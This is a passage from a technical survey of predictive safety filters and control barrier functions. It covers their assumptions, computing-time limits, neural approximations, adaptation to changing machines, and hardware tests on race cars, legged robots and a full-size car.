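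The theorem guarantees that the constraints hold at every step if the filter's first optimization problem has a solution and the initial bound on the estimation error is correct. It also requires a known limit on the sensor noise and a known relation between the state and the measurements. Neither would usually be known when a neural network estimates a robot's position from camera images.

The test used a simulated mass on a nonlinear spring, with only a position sensor. Without the filter, the proposed sine-wave input broke the limits immediately. With the filter, the mass stayed within them for all 60 steps, even though it started near the edge. But the filter was given the exact starting state, which is rarely known on a real machine.

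### A plan that arrives too late

The induction assumes that an input is ready at every step. A stored plan can cover an occasional failure, but if the solver were always too slow, the learner would never act. A plan can also be out of date when it arrives. For example, a car travelling at 5 metres per second moves 20 centimetres during 40 milliseconds of computing. An engineer can correct for this by planning from the state the car is expected to reach, but this adds another prediction error.

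Predictive control barrier functions make it harder to finish the computation in time, because they require two optimisations per step. The computer can solve the slack problem while the learner is still choosing its input, since that problem depends only on the state. Even so, solving both problems took 177 milliseconds on average for a simulated car with a control step of 50 milliseconds.

Didier, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks*, moved most of this work offline. They computed h at 10.9 million states and trained a small neural network ĥ to reproduce it, which took about four hours. During operation, the filter looks for the input u closest to the proposal that satisfies

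ĥ(f(x, u)) ≤ ĥ(x) − D(x),

where D(x) is the decrease that the filter demands. It now has to choose one input instead of fifty, however far ahead the original plans looked. The average time fell to between 3 and 5 milliseconds.

The choice of D involves a compromise. Requiring the largest decrease that any input can achieve ensures that the problem always has a solution, but it leaves the learner almost no freedom. Allowing a small tolerance restores some of that freedom. Requiring a decrease of half of ĥ(x) made the filter intervene less and removed the need for a second optimisation, but it does not guarantee that a suitable input exists.

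For the largest decrease, Didier and colleagues prove that the car returns to a neighbourhood of the safe set. If the network is wrong by at most ε everywhere, it can misjudge a change in h by 2ε, once when the filter computes the largest decrease and again when it picks an input. The true h therefore falls by at least

γ(r) − 4ε

per step, where r is the distance from the safe set and γ(r) grows with r. With γ(r) = 0.2r and ε = 0.01, the proof ensures progress only while r exceeds 0.2. The theorem needs the largest error over all states, whereas the experimenters measured the average error on the training data. Networks with small average errors brought the car close to its limits, but a poorly trained one left it outside.

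Positive errors in h inside the safe set also trigger needless interventions, because the true h is zero everywhere in that set and the filter treats any positive value as a coming violation. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) gives h negative values inside the set, which leaves room for small errors, and extends the analysis to outside disturbances. Its tests used a simulated miniature race car.

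Another method saves time while keeping the guarantee exact. In *Approximate non-linear model predictive control* (2023), a network proposes the whole sequence of planned inputs at once. Checking a sequence takes only a simulation, which is much faster than searching for one. If the sequence fails the check, the controller uses a safe candidate instead, so an inaccurate network reduces performance without compromising safety. The approach resembles the learned backup policy of Li and colleagues and also needs a trustworthy model for the check.

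*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), which studies a drifting car, suggests leaving the filter out after enough training if time is critical. The drone results of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues give reason to doubt this, because even the agents that flew just as well without their filter broke constraints.

### A machine that changes

Tyres wear and batteries weaken, so an error bound that was correct when the engineer collected the data may later be wrong. An outdated bound breaks the same step of the induction as an oversized disturbance, but does so repeatedly. Wabersich and Zeilinger warn that even minor deviations from the assumed model can make a predictive filter fail. Their recovery theorem is of limited use here because it assumes that the disturbances stop.

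Filters that learn during operation can be vulnerable too. The adaptive filter that Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger proposed in 2021 discards parameter values that contradict the data and never restores them. In the earlier example, one measurement narrowed the motor strength θ to between 1.1 and 1.2. If θ then falls to 0.9, the filter keeps planning for braking at least 22% stronger than the motor can deliver.

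Whether the filter detects the weakened motor depends on which disturbances happen to occur. With an input of 0.5 and disturbances of up to 0.1, the motor moves the state by between 0.35 and 0.55. A movement of 0.4 contradicts every remaining value of θ, which at least shows that something has changed, but a movement of 0.5 is compatible with all of them. An engineer who expects slow wear could widen the parameter set a little at every step, but the filter would then become more conservative whenever the learner's inputs were uninformative.

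### Tests on physical machines

Tearle and colleagues ran an early hardware test of a nonlinear predictive filter on miniature race cars, for both autonomous and assisted driving. The filter used slack variables to let plans exceed the state limits, and Didier and colleagues point out that this gives up the rigorous guarantee. This plain form of softening also does not ensure recovery.

*Chronos and CRS* (2022) describes a miniature car and its control software. It includes a filter based on the same work and shows trajectories from simulation and hardware. The filter's planning problem contains no tube or constraint tightening, so the filter has no formal margin for model error. The planning problem also penalises rapid changes of input along the plan, which makes driving smoother but means the filter may alter an input that was already safe.

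Later tests moved to larger machines, where the planning problem is harder to solve in time. *Shield-Loco* (2026) tested a predictive filter on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, walking among obstacles. The filter corrects the robot's planned foot placements, and a learned policy running at 50 Hz moves the legs to match. Each optimisation takes about 200 milliseconds with a horizon of six, or 400 with a horizon of eight, on an external computer connected by cable. The longer horizon led to gentler interventions.

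The policy takes ten to twenty steps for every new plan, but the safety proofs require a certified input at every step. The robot kept its balance between plans because the policy could continue tracking the last footholds. All the hardware runs succeeded, which supports splitting the work between a slow filter and a fast policy but does not certify the individual leg movements.

*FAITH* ran its learned filter on a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, also at 50 steps a second. The hardware tests were qualitative and produced no safety statistics. They also did not measure the effect of sensor noise or delay, both of which would violate the filter's assumption that the current state is known.

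In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a learned filter shared control of a full-size car on a closed course. The car had a motor in each wheel and a positioning system that supplied measurements 200 times a second. Nobody could compute the exact safe set for this car, so the researchers judged their networks against a larger network trained for longer, a comparison that would not reveal a mistake common to both.

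In these tests the filter mostly guarded a learned policy or a driver. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control* (Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues, 2026), the agent explored and learned on the machine itself, a nonlinear laboratory device that moves in one degree of freedom. SOOPER's race car had also learned this way, but under a weaker limit on average cost.

Schäfer and colleagues consider online safety checks often too slow for fast control loops, so they use MPC only before learning starts. With it and a mathematical model of the device, they compute which combinations of state and input let the constraints keep holding afterwards. During learning, the filter only has to project each proposed input onto this precomputed set. On the hardware, the agent explored successfully and its policy converged.

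Computing the safe set in advance removes the risk that the solver finishes late, but it makes the filter depend entirely on the model used for that computation. If the device changes, the engineer has to compute the set again. Like Berkenkamp and colleagues' grid, a table of safe combinations would also suit only small systems, whereas an online planner only has to consider the machine's current state.
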